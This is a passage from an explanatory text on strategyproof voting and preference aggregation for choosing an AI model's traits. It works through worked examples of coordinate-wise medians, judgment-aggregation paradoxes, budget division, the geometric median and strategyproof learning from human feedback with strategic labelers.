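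With two attributes, the combination of medians is feasible whenever the feasible set is convex and everyone's ideal point lies in it. This holds, for example, if a developer cannot make an assistant both very warm and very cautious, or cannot make it very cold without also making it cautious. With three attributes, convexity is not enough. The set with a cap of 10 on the total is convex, but the medians of ideal points in it can fall outside it.

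For attributes that are either on or off, the test passes if each constraint involves only two attributes, such as "swearing requires an informal tone" or "short answers exclude long lists of sources". It fails if some constraint involves three or more and does not follow from simpler ones.

When the test fails, a group can often still use a strategyproof rule that treats all voters alike, but it can't decide everything by simple majority. Nehring and Puppe show that any such rule that can produce every feasible combination must require at least a two-thirds majority for some decisions. A minority can therefore keep the default on those decisions.

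### Attributes that logic ties together

Suppose the group has to decide whether its assistant is open to teenagers and whether it answers questions about drugs. The developer cannot tell teenagers from adults, so teenagers will get answers about drugs exactly when both features are on. But the organizers also have the group vote separately on whether teenagers should get these answers.

| | Open to teenagers | Answers questions about drugs | Teenagers get answers about drugs |
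|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the discursive dilemma, every ballot is consistent, but the majority results form an impossible combination. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) gives the example of a court that votes on whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable, which requires both a valid contract and a breach. A majority can say yes to each of the first two questions and no to the third. The paper traces the problem to work on courts by Kornhauser and Sager in 1986, and earlier versions to 1952 and 1922. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a general version. According to *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014), their theorem shows that no procedure that satisfies certain natural conditions can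 avoid this kind of paradox.

Majority voting on each attribute separately can select a combination that cannot be built. Suppose three people vote on three demands: that the AI be open to teenagers, that it answer questions about drugs, and that it give teenagers no answers about drugs. Any two of these demands are compatible, but all three together are not. Each demand can still win the votes of a different pair of people, so all three pass even though nobody supports all of them. The intersection property rules this out. It requires that, when demands conflict only as a full set, any groups large enough to pass each of them have at least one member in common. All the demands could then pass only if that person supported every one of them, which cannot happen when each person votes for a combination that can be built.

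The organizers could drop the third question and let the other two settle it, since all four combinations of the remaining features are feasible. But Ben might then have a reason to lie. Suppose he mainly wants to keep answers about drugs away from teenagers. If he votes honestly, both features win and teenagers get the answers, so he does better by voting against opening the assistant to teenagers, which limits the answers to adults. Dropping the question therefore replaces the problem of an infeasible combination with a preference interaction, because whether Ben wants the assistant open to teenagers depends on whether it answers questions about drugs.

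If people may hold preferences like Ben's, Nehring and Puppe's counting condition leaves only one strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike and can produce all four combinations. That rule turns a feature on only when everybody wants it, so each person can veto either feature. In the example, the assistant would be closed to teenagers and would not answer questions about drugs.

### How often constraints force a dictatorship

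For attributes with continuous scales, Barberà and colleagues show that essentially all the feasible sets they study allow a strategyproof rule that is not dictatorial. Such a rule may still be very unequal. In their example for a feasible set with an irregular outline, one person decides the outcome within a box, and the group can leave the box only if everyone agrees. They do not recommend this rule, but use it to show that full dictatorship is avoidable.

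The two papers do not contradict each other, although the 1997 paper sounds more pessimistic because, according to its abstract, impossibility theorems follow in most applications. That earlier paper deals with finite sets of alternatives and covers preferences ranging up to completely unrestricted ones, for which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem holds.

Attributes that are only on or off do produce dictatorships, and a small change in the constraints can make the difference. Nehring and Puppe (2005), in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part II*, find the exact condition under which only dictatorial rules are strategyproof, and they illustrate it with hiring decisions. We can put their cases in terms of three optional features of an assistant, with everybody's ideal point feasible:

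| Constraint | Strategyproof rules that can produce every feasible combination |
|---|---|
| At least one feature must be on | Equal treatment is possible, for instance by turning on any feature that a third of the voters want |
| At least one must be on, and the first two exclude each other | Equal treatment is possible, but any one person can turn on the third feature |
| At least one must be on, but not all three | One person decides everything |

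The dictatorship in the last row comes from combining a lower and an upper limit. With only one of these limits, a rule could treat people equally.

Some feasible sets don't force a full dictatorship but do require a local dictator, a person who decides alone whenever everybody's ideal point lies in a certain part of the set. Nehring and Puppe prove that any feasible set that doesn't require a local dictator permits a rule that treats all voters alike, at least for some number of voters.

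### People who want more than the developer can build

So far, we have assumed that everyone's ideal point is feasible. This is often unrealistic, because a person may want more of every attribute than the developer can deliver. Barberà, Massó and Neme themselves later called it a strong assumption.

Suppose the group votes only on caution and warmth, which can total at most 10. Ana would like (10,10), but on the ballot she is supposed to report her best feasible point, which is (5,5). Ben reports (0,6) and Chloe reports (4,0).

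| Ana's report | Outcome | Ana's loss |
|---|---|---|
| (5,5) (honest) | (4,5) | 61 |
| (4,6) | (4,6) | 52 |

The medians satisfy the intersection property here, and both outcomes are feasible. Ana's preferences are also separable. But she asked for warmth 5 only because caution 5 would have used up the rest of the effort. When caution is 4, one unit of effort is left over, and she wants it spent on warmth. Her best feasible level of warmth therefore depends on the level of caution, so the cap has the same effect as a preference interaction.

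Asking for people's true ideal points would not solve the problem, because the argument about two majorities works only if the member they share has a feasible ideal point. If Ana reported (10,10), Ben (8,0) and Chloe (0,8), the medians would be (8,8).

The group can solve it by putting fewer combinations on the ballot. If each attribute is capped at 5, the developer can build everything on the ballot, and the possible outcomes again form a product space. Barberà and colleagues note that the usual rules then remain strategyproof when people vote for their best point on the ballot. Ana now honestly reports (5,5), Ben (0,5) and Chloe (4,0), and the outcome is (4,5). Ana can no longer get the extra unit of warmth. However, the group gives up half of the feasible region, including (0,6) and (10,0), even if everyone comes to want one of those.

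*Voting by Committees under Constraints* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 2005) analyzes votes on on/off attributes when a voter's favorite combination may be impossible to build. Suppose an assistant can give one-sentence answers or list its sources in full, but not both. Ana would most like both, then sources alone, then short answers alone, then neither. Ben wants only short answers, and Chloe wants neither. Under majority voting on each feature, if Ana votes honestly for sources, each feature gets one vote and neither wins. If she votes for short answers instead, they win, which she prefers to getting neither.

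The constraint in this example involves only two features, so majority voting would be strategyproof if everyone's ideal point were feasible. If people may want both features, a strategyproof rule has to let one person choose between short answers, sources and neither.

How far that person's power extends depends on which preferences people can have. Suppose the assistant can also make jokes or not, whether or not it gives sources. If preferences are additive, meaning that each feature has a fixed value to a person and the values add up, the group can still settle jokes by majority. If all separable preferences are possible, one person must decide everything. With separable preferences, someone may like both short answers and sources in any assistant, but prefer short answers to sources if it jokes and sources to short answers if it doesn't. If that person decides between short answers and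 sources, they have a reason to influence the vote on jokes.

In general, Barberà and colleagues split the attributes into the smallest groups that the rule can settle independently. If voters' preferences are additive, each group with three or more feasible settings needs its own dictator. If voters can have any separable preferences, every strategyproof rule with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial unless those outcomes form a product space. Restricting the ballot to a product space avoids a dictator here as well. For example, voters could rule out one-sentence answers before voting on sources and jokes by majority.

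### Dividing a fixed budget

If everybody wants as much as possible of every attribute, only combinations that use all the available effort are worth considering, so the group is dividing a fixed budget. Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide a fixed number of training examples among caution, warmth and neutrality. Ana wants the percentages to be (80,20,0) and Ben wants (80,0,20). The three shares must add up to 100, but taking the median for each attribute separately does not ensure that they will.

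One family of rules, described in *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026), solves this with phantom votes that move. With *n* voters there are *n* + 1 phantoms, which all start at 0. As they rise, so does the median of the real and phantom votes for each use. The phantoms stop when the medians add up to the whole budget. Rules in the family differ in how fast each phantom moves. With two voters, the rule called Independent Markets keeps one phantom at 0, raises a second, and raises a third twice as fast as the second. For Ana and Ben, the phantoms stop at 0, 30 and 60.

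| Use | Ana | Ben | Phantoms | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 80 | 80 | 0, 30, 60 | 60 |
| Warmth | 20 | 0 | 0, 30, 60 | 20 |
| Neutrality | 0 | 20 | 0, 30, 60 | 20 |

These rules are strategyproof if each person's dissatisfaction is the sum of the differences between the actual shares and their ideal shares. For example, suppose Ana reports (82,18,0). If the phantoms stayed where they were, caution would still get 60 and warmth would fall to 18, leaving two points unassigned. The phantoms therefore rise until caution gets 62. Caution is now two points closer to Ana's ideal and warmth is two points further from it, so her dissatisfaction is still 40.

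The same argument holds in general. With the phantoms fixed, a lie can only move the medians away from the liar's ideal shares. The phantoms then shift to restore the total, but this moves the shares by no more than the lie did, so the result is no closer to the liar's ideal than an honest vote would have produced.

The argument holds only if a point of caution matters exactly as much as a point of warmth. If Ana cares twice as much about caution, her lie lowers her dissatisfaction from 60 to 58. Brandt and colleagues show with this example that the lie also helps her under Leontief preferences, where a person judges a division by the use that gets the smallest fraction of its ideal share. An honest report gives caution 60 of the 80 points Ana wants, or 75 percent. The lie raises this to 77.5 percent, and warmth still gets 90 percent of the points she wants for it.

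More varied preferences again lead to dictatorship. Nehring and Puppe study groups that divide a budget among three or more public goods in whole units. If each person's value for a division is the sum of their values for the goods, and those values can follow any increasing functions with diminishing returns, every strategyproof rule that can produce all divisions is dictatorial. If everybody values one particular good at the same constant rate per unit, there are strategyproof rules that treat people alike.

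Even where the moving phantoms are strategyproof, they can be inefficient. Ana and Ben both want 80 percent for caution but get 60, and both would prefer (80,10,10). One rule in the family avoids this inefficiency by maximizing the total overlap between the outcome and people's ideal shares, but it can neglect minorities. Independent Markets is proportional, at least when each person wants the whole budget to go to one use. If a third of the voters want only warmth, warmth gets a third. Brandt and colleagues proved that with three or more uses, no rule can be strategyproof, efficient and proportional for people who judge an outcome by adding up its differences from their ideal shares.

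Cembrano and colleagues measure how much total overlap a rule must lose to be proportional. They introduce UtilProp, a moving-phantom rule that always achieves at least as much total overlap as any other known strategyproof and proportional rule. With three uses, the best possible total can be up to about 1.37 times UtilProp's, and no proportional rule can guarantee a better ratio. With nine uses, the ratio is 2.

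The conflict disappears when people have Leontief preferences. Brandt and colleagues show that choosing the division that maximizes the product of everyone's utilities is efficient and proportional, and that no person or group can gain by lying. For Ana and Ben, that division is about (66.7, 16.7, 16.7), which gives each of them five sixths of every share they want. But organizers can't tell which kind of preference people have from a ballot that asks only for ideal shares, so they need to find out before they choose a rule.

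## What voting attribute by attribute costs

If everyone's preferences are separable and single-peaked and the developer can build every combination, no single person can gain by misreporting under the coordinate-wise median. The median can still pick an assistant that everyone likes less than some other assistant.

Suppose caution, warmth and neutrality each run from 0 to 1, and people rank assistants by straight-line distance from their ideal points. Ana wants only caution, so her ideal point is (1,0,0). Ben wants only warmth, (0,1,0), and Chloe wants only neutrality, (0,0,1). Two of the three want 0 on each attribute, so taking the median of each attribute gives (0,0,0), which is at distance 1 from each ideal point. All three prefer (1/3,1/3,1/3), which is at distance about 0.82 from each.

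To reach that outcome, the three would have to trade. Ana would accept a little warmth and neutrality in return for some caution, and the other two would accept similar terms. Separate votes prevent this trade because on each attribute one person wants an increase and two oppose it.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how people compare one large error with several small ones. If Ana added up her errors, her total would be 1 at the median, (0,0,0), and 4/3 at (1/3,1/3,1/3), so she would rather keep the median. When everyone adds up errors this way, the coordinate-wise median minimizes the total error across all voters and is therefore always efficient.

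The same thing can happen with attributes that are on or off. Suppose Ana wants only jokes, Ben only emoji and Chloe only lists of sources. Each feature loses two votes to one, so the assistant has none. But if each person cares more about getting their own feature than about avoiding the other two, they would all prefer an assistant with all three features to one with none.

### Two attributes and three

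With two attributes, the coordinate-wise median of an odd number of people is always efficient. In the usual example, the ideal points are (5,5), (2,8) and (9,9), and the outcome is (5,8). Suppose someone proposes less caution and more warmth. A majority wants caution of at least 5, and a majority wants warmth of at most 8. Any two majorities share a member, here Ana, and the proposal moves both attributes away from what she wants. For the same reason, someone would object to any other proposal. With three attributes, three majorities may have no member in common, so nobody may object to a change in all three.

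Nehring and Puppe prove in *Efficient and Strategy-Proof Voting Rules* that if people may have any multidimensional single-peaked preferences, a strategyproof rule for two attributes is efficient exactly when the same coalitions win every decision, upward or downward, on both attributes. With three or more attributes, only a dictatorship is both strategyproof and efficient. Their general result, which also covers outcomes that do not form a product space, is that an efficient strategyproof rule requires either a median space of at most two dimensions or a person who is almost a dictator.

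The condition on coalitions excludes some attractive rules for two attributes. In the earlier example, any one of the three people could raise caution, and warmth was set by the median, which gave (9,8). Under Euclidean preferences, all three would prefer (8.5,8.3). Chloe would give up half a level of caution for a little more warmth, and Ana and Ben would accept the extra warmth to lower caution. A group that makes one attribute easier to raise than to lower, or that uses phantoms as a default, is therefore no longer guaranteed an efficient outcome.

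For Euclidean preferences on the plane, the result is older. Kim and Roush's theorem, mentioned earlier, allows phantoms. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, report a result by Peters, van der Stel and Storcken. With an odd number of people, the only anonymous, efficient and strategyproof rules are coordinate-wise medians without phantoms, along some pair of perpendicular axes. Nehring and Puppe reach the same conclusion without assuming that everyone measures distance in the same way. They also correct Border and Jordan's claim that efficiency forces a dictatorship even with two attributes. The published proof of that claim works only for two voters.

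With more attributes, the ordinary median keeps part of its efficiency. Nehring and Puppe prove that a change can benefit everyone only if it alters at least three attributes at once. In the example with three attributes, (1/3,1/3,0) would suit Ana and Ben but not Chloe. Organizers who know only the ideal points cannot be sure that any particular change would benefit everyone.

### Agreements to misreport

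If Ana, Ben and Chloe all report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), that is the outcome. Strategyproofness does not rule this out, because it only applies to one person misreporting at a time.

Two of them can do even better by reporting the same point, because a point reported by two out of three people is the median, but this leaves the third person worse off. If Ana and Ben both report (1/2,1/2,0), their distance from the outcome falls from 1 to 0.71, and Chloe's rises to 1.22.

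Voters can gain from such deals even when the outcome is efficient. In the example with two attributes, the outcome (5,8) is at distance 3 from both Ana and Ben. If both report (3.5,6.5), that becomes the outcome, and their distances fall to 2.12 while Chloe's rises from 4.12 to 6.04.

A rule is group-strategyproof if no group of voters can make all its members better off by misreporting. The median has this property on a single attribute. Tang, Yu and Zhao prove in *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* (2018) that with two or more attributes, every rule without randomness that is unanimous and group-strategyproof is dictatorial. Their theorem covers straight-line distance and many related measures. They credit the result for straight-line distance to Bordes and colleagues.

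But an agreement to misreport is hard to keep. Here are the possible results if Ana and Ben agree to report (1/2,1/2,0) in the three-attribute example and Chloe votes honestly.

| Ana | Ben | Outcome | Ana's distance | Ben's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps the deal | keeps the deal | (1/2,1/2,0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| votes honestly | keeps the deal | (1/2,0,0) | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| keeps the deal | votes honestly | (0,1/2,0) | 1.12 | 0.50 |
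| votes honestly | votes honestly | (0,0,0) | 1 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Ben does, Ana does better by breaking her promise, because an honest vote is always her best reply under a strategyproof rule. The agreement among all three is only slightly more stable. No one person can change the result by leaving it, but if Ana and Ben both vote honestly again, the outcome is (1/3,1/3,0), which they both prefer.

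Peleg and Sudhölter (1998) prove in *Single-Peakedness and Coalition-Proofness* that generalized median voter schemes are coalition-proof in several dimensions. Roughly, this means that a group cannot gain from an agreement that its members would have no reason to break. This gives more protection when votes are secret, because members can't check whether the others kept to a deal. If votes are public, or if one organization controls several votes, a deal may hold even when members have reason to break it.

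### How large the loss can be

To measure the loss, theorists add up everyone's distance from the outcome and divide by the smallest total any combination could achieve. In the example with three attributes, the totals are 3 and 2.45, a ratio of 1.22. In the example with two, (5,8) has a total of 10.12. The smallest possible total is 9.57, at about (4.94,6.45), so the ratio is 1.06. Moving there would help Ana but hurt Ben and Chloe, which is why (5,8) can be efficient without having the smallest total.

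Goel and Hann-Caruthers found the exact worst case for two attributes and an odd number *n* of people:

√2 · √(*n*² + 1) / (*n* + 1).

When three people vote on two attributes, taking the median of each attribute separately can make the total distance to their ideal points up to √5/2, or about 1.12, times the smallest possible total. This worst case occurs when, for example, their ideal points are (1,5), (9,5) and (5,7). The median is (5,5), with a total distance of 10, while (5,7) has a total of 8.94. As the group grows, the worst-case ratio rises toward √2, or about 1.41.

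*Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (Gravin and Jia, 2025) proves that the ratio for the coordinate-wise median never exceeds √(6√3 − 8), which is just under 1.55, however many attributes there are. It also gives examples that come close to this figure when there are many attributes, so the bound cannot be much improved. The best bound known before was √*d* for *d* attributes, which would allow a ratio of more than 3 with ten attributes, and many researchers assumed that the true worst case also grew like √*d*. The older bound holds because the coordinate-wise median minimizes the total when each person adds up the errors on all attributes, and that sum can exceed the straight-line distance by a factor of up to √*d*. If people judge an assistant only by its largest error, the ratio can be higher than 1.55, but it never exceeds 3.

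This result is reassuring for a group voting on many attributes, but it assumes that everyone gives the attributes equal weight and that one person's smaller distance can make up for another's larger one. The guarantee is weaker if the distances are squared before they are added, so that large errors count for more. Gershkov and colleagues note that the total squared distance is then at most twice the minimum, because the median of a set of numbers is never more than one standard deviation from their mean.

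By comparison, a dictatorship can produce an outcome *n* − 1 times worse than the best one if everyone except the dictator agrees. A group of 99 that insisted on a group-strategyproof rule would risk an outcome 98 times worse than the best.

Jia shows that, for three or more people and any number of attributes, no anonymous strategyproof rule without randomness has a better worst case than the coordinate-wise median. By his theorem on separate votes, any rule that did better could be replaced by one that picks a fixed rank on each axis and has a worst case at least as good. Reversing an axis turns a rule that picks the second lowest report into one that picks the second highest, with the same worst case. The outcomes under all reversals are the corners of a box that contains the median. Total distance is a convex function, so it is no greater at the median than at the worst corner. The median's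 worst case is therefore no worse than that of the fixed-rank rule.

Treating people unequally can help in a small group. Suppose four people have the ideal points (1,1,1), (2,0,0), (0,2,0) and (0,0,2), so the reports on each attribute are 0, 0, 1 and 2. If the rule takes the lower of the two middle reports, the outcome is (0,0,0). Its total distance from the ideal points is 7.73, compared with 5.20 for (1,1,1), a ratio of about 1.49. If the rule counts the first person's report twice, the outcome is (1,1,1). Jia proves that this second rule's ratio never exceeds √2, while every coordinate-wise median for four people and at least three attributes has a worst case of at least (1 + 2√3)/3, or about 1.49. But the second rule gives one person a good deal of power, because that person can pick any level between the lowest and highest reports of the others. In large groups, unequal treatment has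 no such advantage.

### Combinations that nobody voted for

The coordinate-wise median often picks a combination that is no voter's ideal point. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, give extreme examples of this for yes-or-no decisions. In one, 13 voters choose a president, a senator and a representative. The version below replaces the three offices with three features of an assistant.

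| Jokes | Emoji | Sources | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 3 |
| on | on | off | 1 |
| on | off | on | 1 |
| on | off | off | 1 |
| off | on | on | 0 |
| off | on | off | 3 |
| off | off | on | 3 |
| off | off | off | 1 |

Jokes lose by 7 votes to 6, while emoji and sources each win by 7 to 6. The assistant therefore uses emoji and lists sources but makes no jokes, which is the only combination that nobody chose.

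Voting issue by issue can produce a combination of results that few or no voters chose, as it did in California in November 1990. Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions, and Brams and colleagues examined data from about 1.8 million ballots in Los Angeles County. No voter sided with the county's majority on all 28, which is unsurprising because there are about 268 million ways to answer 28 yes/no questions. Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot are stronger evidence. The majorities voted yes, no and yes, but fewer than 6 percent of voters chose that combination, while 26 percent voted yes on all three and 25 percent voted no on all three.

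With only two yes/no questions, the winning combination can rank as low as third of the four in popularity. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18 percent of its members voted for both.

None of this proves that a majority would have preferred a different combination, as Brams and colleagues stress. They also prove a result in favor of separate votes. If each combination gains a point for every voter's answer it matches and loses a point for every one it doesn't, the combination that wins the separate votes always has the highest score. In the example with 13 voters, it matches 21 of the 39 individual answers, and no other combination matches more.

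Whether the paradox is a real problem therefore depends on what the voters want. If their preferences are separable and they care about each question equally, a patchwork is the best available compromise. Voters who supported the environmental bonds as a package, and would rather have had none than two, did not have separable preferences.

Brams and colleagues discuss letting people vote for whole combinations, for instance by approving as many as they like. But the number of combinations doubles with each added feature, and by Le Breton and Sen's theorem, a rule that doesn't decide each feature separately will generally give some people a reason to misreport their preferences.

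### Which attributes go on the ballot

The result also depends on how the group describes the options. With Euclidean preferences, the vote on caution and warmth and the earlier vote on their sum and difference are both strategyproof and efficient, so the group can't use either property, or a comparison of the totals, to choose between them.

| Rule | Outcome | Total distance | Total squared distance |
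|---|---|---|---|
| Medians of caution and warmth | (5,8) | 10.12 | 35.0 |
| Medians of sum and difference | (5,5) | 9.90 | 50.0 |
| Mean | (5.33,7.33) | 9.78 | 33.3 |
| Point with the smallest total distance | (4.94,6.45) | 9.57 | 36.1 |

Voting on the sum and the difference slightly reduces the total distance but greatly increases the total of squared distances, because it leaves Chloe far from the outcome.

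The mean of the members' ideal points minimizes the total squared distance to them. The mean does not depend on the choice of axes, but the medians do, so Gershkov and colleagues look for the axes that bring the medians closest to the mean. They study large groups whose members' ideal points come from a known type of distribution. If members' ideal levels of the two attributes are independent, voting on the original attributes is usually not the best choice. Under fairly mild conditions, turning the axes slightly in either direction improves the result.

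Suppose many people want a little of each attribute and a few want a lot, so that the ideal levels follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The median level is then 0.69. Separate votes on the two attributes give (0.69, 0.69), and the average squared distance from people's ideals is 9.4 percent above the minimum. A vote on the sum and the difference gives (0.84, 0.84), which is only 2.6 percent above it. The difference is distributed symmetrically around zero, so its median equals its mean. The sum is less skewed than either attribute, so its median is proportionally closer to its mean.

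Gershkov and colleagues show that voting on the sum and the difference achieves at least 88 percent of the best possible welfare for a broad family of distributions in which the two attributes are independent and identically distributed. But it can do worse than voting on each attribute separately. In one of their examples, 40 percent of people want a level of 0, 30 percent want 0.45 and 30 percent want 1, independently for each attribute. The separate medians are almost at the mean, and switching to the sum and the difference makes the squared distance from the mean about 19 times larger.

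Organizers could therefore improve the outcome by choosing the attributes well, if they knew the general shape of people's preferences. They could also choose attributes that favor the outcome they want, and individual ballots would look just as honest.

### The geometric median

The last row of the table is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. If each person pulled the outcome toward their own report with the same force, however far away it was, the outcome would settle at this point. The geometric median does not depend on the choice of axes. It never leaves the region spanned by the reports, so it is always efficient under Euclidean preferences. For the ideal points (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), it gives (1/3,1/3,1/3).

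However, it is not strategyproof. It is anonymous and efficient, and on the plane only coordinate-wise medians combine those two properties with strategyproofness. Ben gains nothing by reporting a point further out in the same direction, because his pull on the outcome stays the same, but he can gain by changing the direction. His best misreport is about (2,8.9) instead of (2,8), which moves the outcome from (4.94,6.45) to (5.07,6.92) and reduces his distance to it from 3.33 to 3.26, or about 2 percent. Ana and Chloe could each reduce theirs by less than 1 percent.

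Other cases are worse. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) give an example with three people in which honesty leaves one of them about 15 percent further from the outcome than the best lie would. They also prove that this percentage has no upper limit. The extreme cases can arise when almost everyone's ideal points lie along one line and the liar's ideal point is in just the right place.

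For large groups, a proven bound limits how much a person can gain by misreporting, and it depends on how unevenly opinion is spread. The bound holds with high probability if the others' reports come independently from a smooth distribution over five or more attributes. If opinion is equally divided in every direction, the gain approaches zero as the group grows. The bound is looser if people disagree much more about some attributes than others, and looser still for a person who cares most about the attributes that divide the group.

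Choosing between the two medians means weighing a known loss of welfare against an uncertain amount of lying. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the coordinate-wise median increases total distance by 6 percent, while under the geometric median Ben could gain 2 percent by lying. The geometric median seems the better choice in a small group with no sharp divisions, but it is riskier when one attribute, such as political neutrality, divides people far more than the rest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious cycle in that case. Each person gains by reporting a point closer to the main line of disagreement, which makes the reports look more polarized and gives others more reason to do the same. Eventually the result could depend only on the most divisive attribute. They suggest rescaling the attributes before taking the geometric median, so that people pull less strongly along the divisive ones, but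 finding the right scale in general remains an open problem.

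## Proposals for training AI systems on strategic feedback

So far, Ana, Ben and Chloe have reported the levels they want. AI developers usually ask labelers to compare pairs of answers instead, and infer from the comparisons what the labelers want. A labeler who cares how the assistant turns out can misreport by deliberately choosing the answer they like less.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) use medians to discourage strategic feedback. They describe each answer by a list of features, such as how cautious and how warm it is, and assume that a labeler's reward from an answer is a weighted sum of its features. If a labeler gives caution a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of −1, an answer with caution 3 and warmth 4 is worth 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 points. Labelers sometimes choose the answer they like less, but less often when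 the difference in reward is large. An honest labeler chooses an answer worth one point more 73 percent of the time, and one worth three points more 95 percent of the time. A dishonest labeler chooses as if they had different weights. The developer wants to maximize the average reward across labelers.

### Exaggerating about a feature nobody cares about

Suppose the developer estimates each labeler's weights and picks the answer with the highest total reward. Ten labelers care only about accuracy and an eleventh cares only about humor, each with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about length. The rule accepts weights of up to 10.

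| | Accuracy | Humor | Length | Total reward, all honest | Total reward as reported after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 9.95 |

If everyone is honest, A wins easily. But if the eleventh labeler pretends to care only about length, with a weight of 10, B wins. The liar gains 0.1, and the true total falls from 9.9 to 0.1. This example is an instance of a general construction by Kleine Buening and colleagues, which shows that a single strategic labeler can destroy almost all the welfare an existing method would otherwise achieve. It relies on one report being allowed to weigh as much as all the others together.

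Methods that protect the worst-off labeler can also be manipulated. Suppose Ana cares only about the first of two features, with a weight of 1, and Ben gives each a weight of ½. Answer A has features (½,½) and answer B has (¾,0). A gives both people ½, while B gives Ana ¾ and Ben only ⅜, so the method picks A. If Ana pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, A appears to give her 0, and the method picks B, which she prefers.

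A developer could try to reward people for honest feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists schemes that adapt the payments used in auctions, and older ones that pay people for subjective answers nobody can check. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a platform that adjusts each worker's weight after every round, aiming to give honest workers more influence or pay than they could get by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. They describe an earlier reweighting method as a search for the most accurate labeler, which makes more sense for questions of fact than for questions of taste.

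### What strategyproofness can cost

Without payments or further assumptions, strategyproofness can be very expensive. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labelers, any strategyproof method must in the worst case do *k* times worse than the best policy. (A policy specifies how the assistant responds to each prompt.)

The proof gives every possible answer a feature of its own, so labelers can rank the answers in any order. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then applies, and a strategyproof method without lotteries must either obey one labeler or only ever choose between two answers. Suppose it obeys Ana. She values answer A at 1 and answer B at just under 1, while Ben and Chloe value B at 1 and A at almost nothing. The method picks A, which has a total value of about 1, although B's total is about 3. With a thousand labelers, the method could do a thousand times worse than the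 best policy. If the method only chooses between two answers, in some cases everyone finds both nearly worthless. Allowing lotteries doesn't remove the problem.

In this construction, making one answer more frequent makes others less frequent, so the average amounts of the features must add up to a fixed total. The same paper's algorithm avoids the lower bound by assuming that no such trade-off exists.

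### The pessimistic median

The algorithm is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's choices most probable. It has five steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set that very probably contains the weights the labeler reported.
3. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's confidence set and take the median on each feature. Do this for every possible selection, which gives a set of possible medians.
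4. Score each policy by its reward under whichever of these medians is worst for it.
5. Choose the policy with the best score.

The last two steps are the pessimistic part. They keep the developer from choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it.

To see why the medians discourage lying, suppose the algorithm knows everyone's reported weights exactly. A policy produces some average level of each feature across all prompts. Its reward is

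*μ*₁*z*₁ + *μ*₂*z*₂ + … + *μ*<sub>*d*</sub>*z*<sub>*d*</sub>,

where *μ*<sub>*j*</sub> is the median weight on feature *j* and *z*<sub>*j*</sub> is the average level of that feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the achievable averages form a box, which is a product space in the terms used earlier. If each average can be anything from −1 to 1 whatever the others are, the algorithm can maximize each term separately. It sets a feature to 1 if its median weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative. The size of the median weight makes no difference.

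Here are some weights for our three people.

| | Caution | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.5 | 1 |
| Ben | −1 | 2 |
| Chloe | 4 | −1 |
| Median | −0.5 | 1 |
| Level chosen | −1 | 1 |

Chloe would like more caution, but Ana and Ben both have negative weights, so nothing she reports can make the median positive. Ana and Ben already have the level of caution they like best. With an odd number of labelers, the rule is a majority vote on whether each feature should be as high or as low as possible. It is strategyproof for the same reason as the on/off votes described earlier.

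### Where the box matters

If the achievable averages do not form a box, the sizes of the weights matter again, and so does exaggeration. Suppose an assistant faces three equally common questions, each with two possible answers, A and B. The table shows how much choosing A instead of tossing a coin adds to the assistant's average caution and warmth. Choosing B subtracts the same amounts.

| Question | Caution | Warmth |
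|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 |

The assistant can reach caution 2 or warmth 2, but not both, because they require different answers to question 3. Now suppose Ana's weights are (3,2), Ben's are (1,5) and Chloe's are (6,4). Everyone wants more of both features, so the assistant should choose A on the first two questions. The median weights are 3 for caution and 4 for warmth, so it chooses B on question 3 and ends up at (0,2), which is worth 4 to Ana. She can do better by exaggerating her weight for caution, without changing its sign. If she reports 5 instead of 3, the median for caution rises to 5, so the assistant chooses A on question 3 and ends up at (2,0), which is worth 6 to her.

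The box assumption is demanding. A feature's average can reach its maximum only if nearly every answer is as high on that feature as the prompt allows. To reach every corner of the box, the assistant therefore needs an extreme answer to nearly every prompt for each possible pattern of highs and lows across all the features. With 15 features, there are 32,768 such patterns.

Linear rewards also cannot represent the preferences of someone like the original Ana, who wanted caution 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, because a weighted sum makes more caution always better or always worse. The developer could represent her preference by adding the square of caution as a second feature, since −(*c* − 5)² equals 10*c* − *c*² − 25. But the possible feature averages would then no longer form a box, because average caution limits the average of its square. If average caution is 0, the average square must also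 be 0, and if average caution is 5, the average square must be between 25 and 50. The guarantees therefore suit features that each person wants as high or as low as possible.

### How approximate the guarantees are

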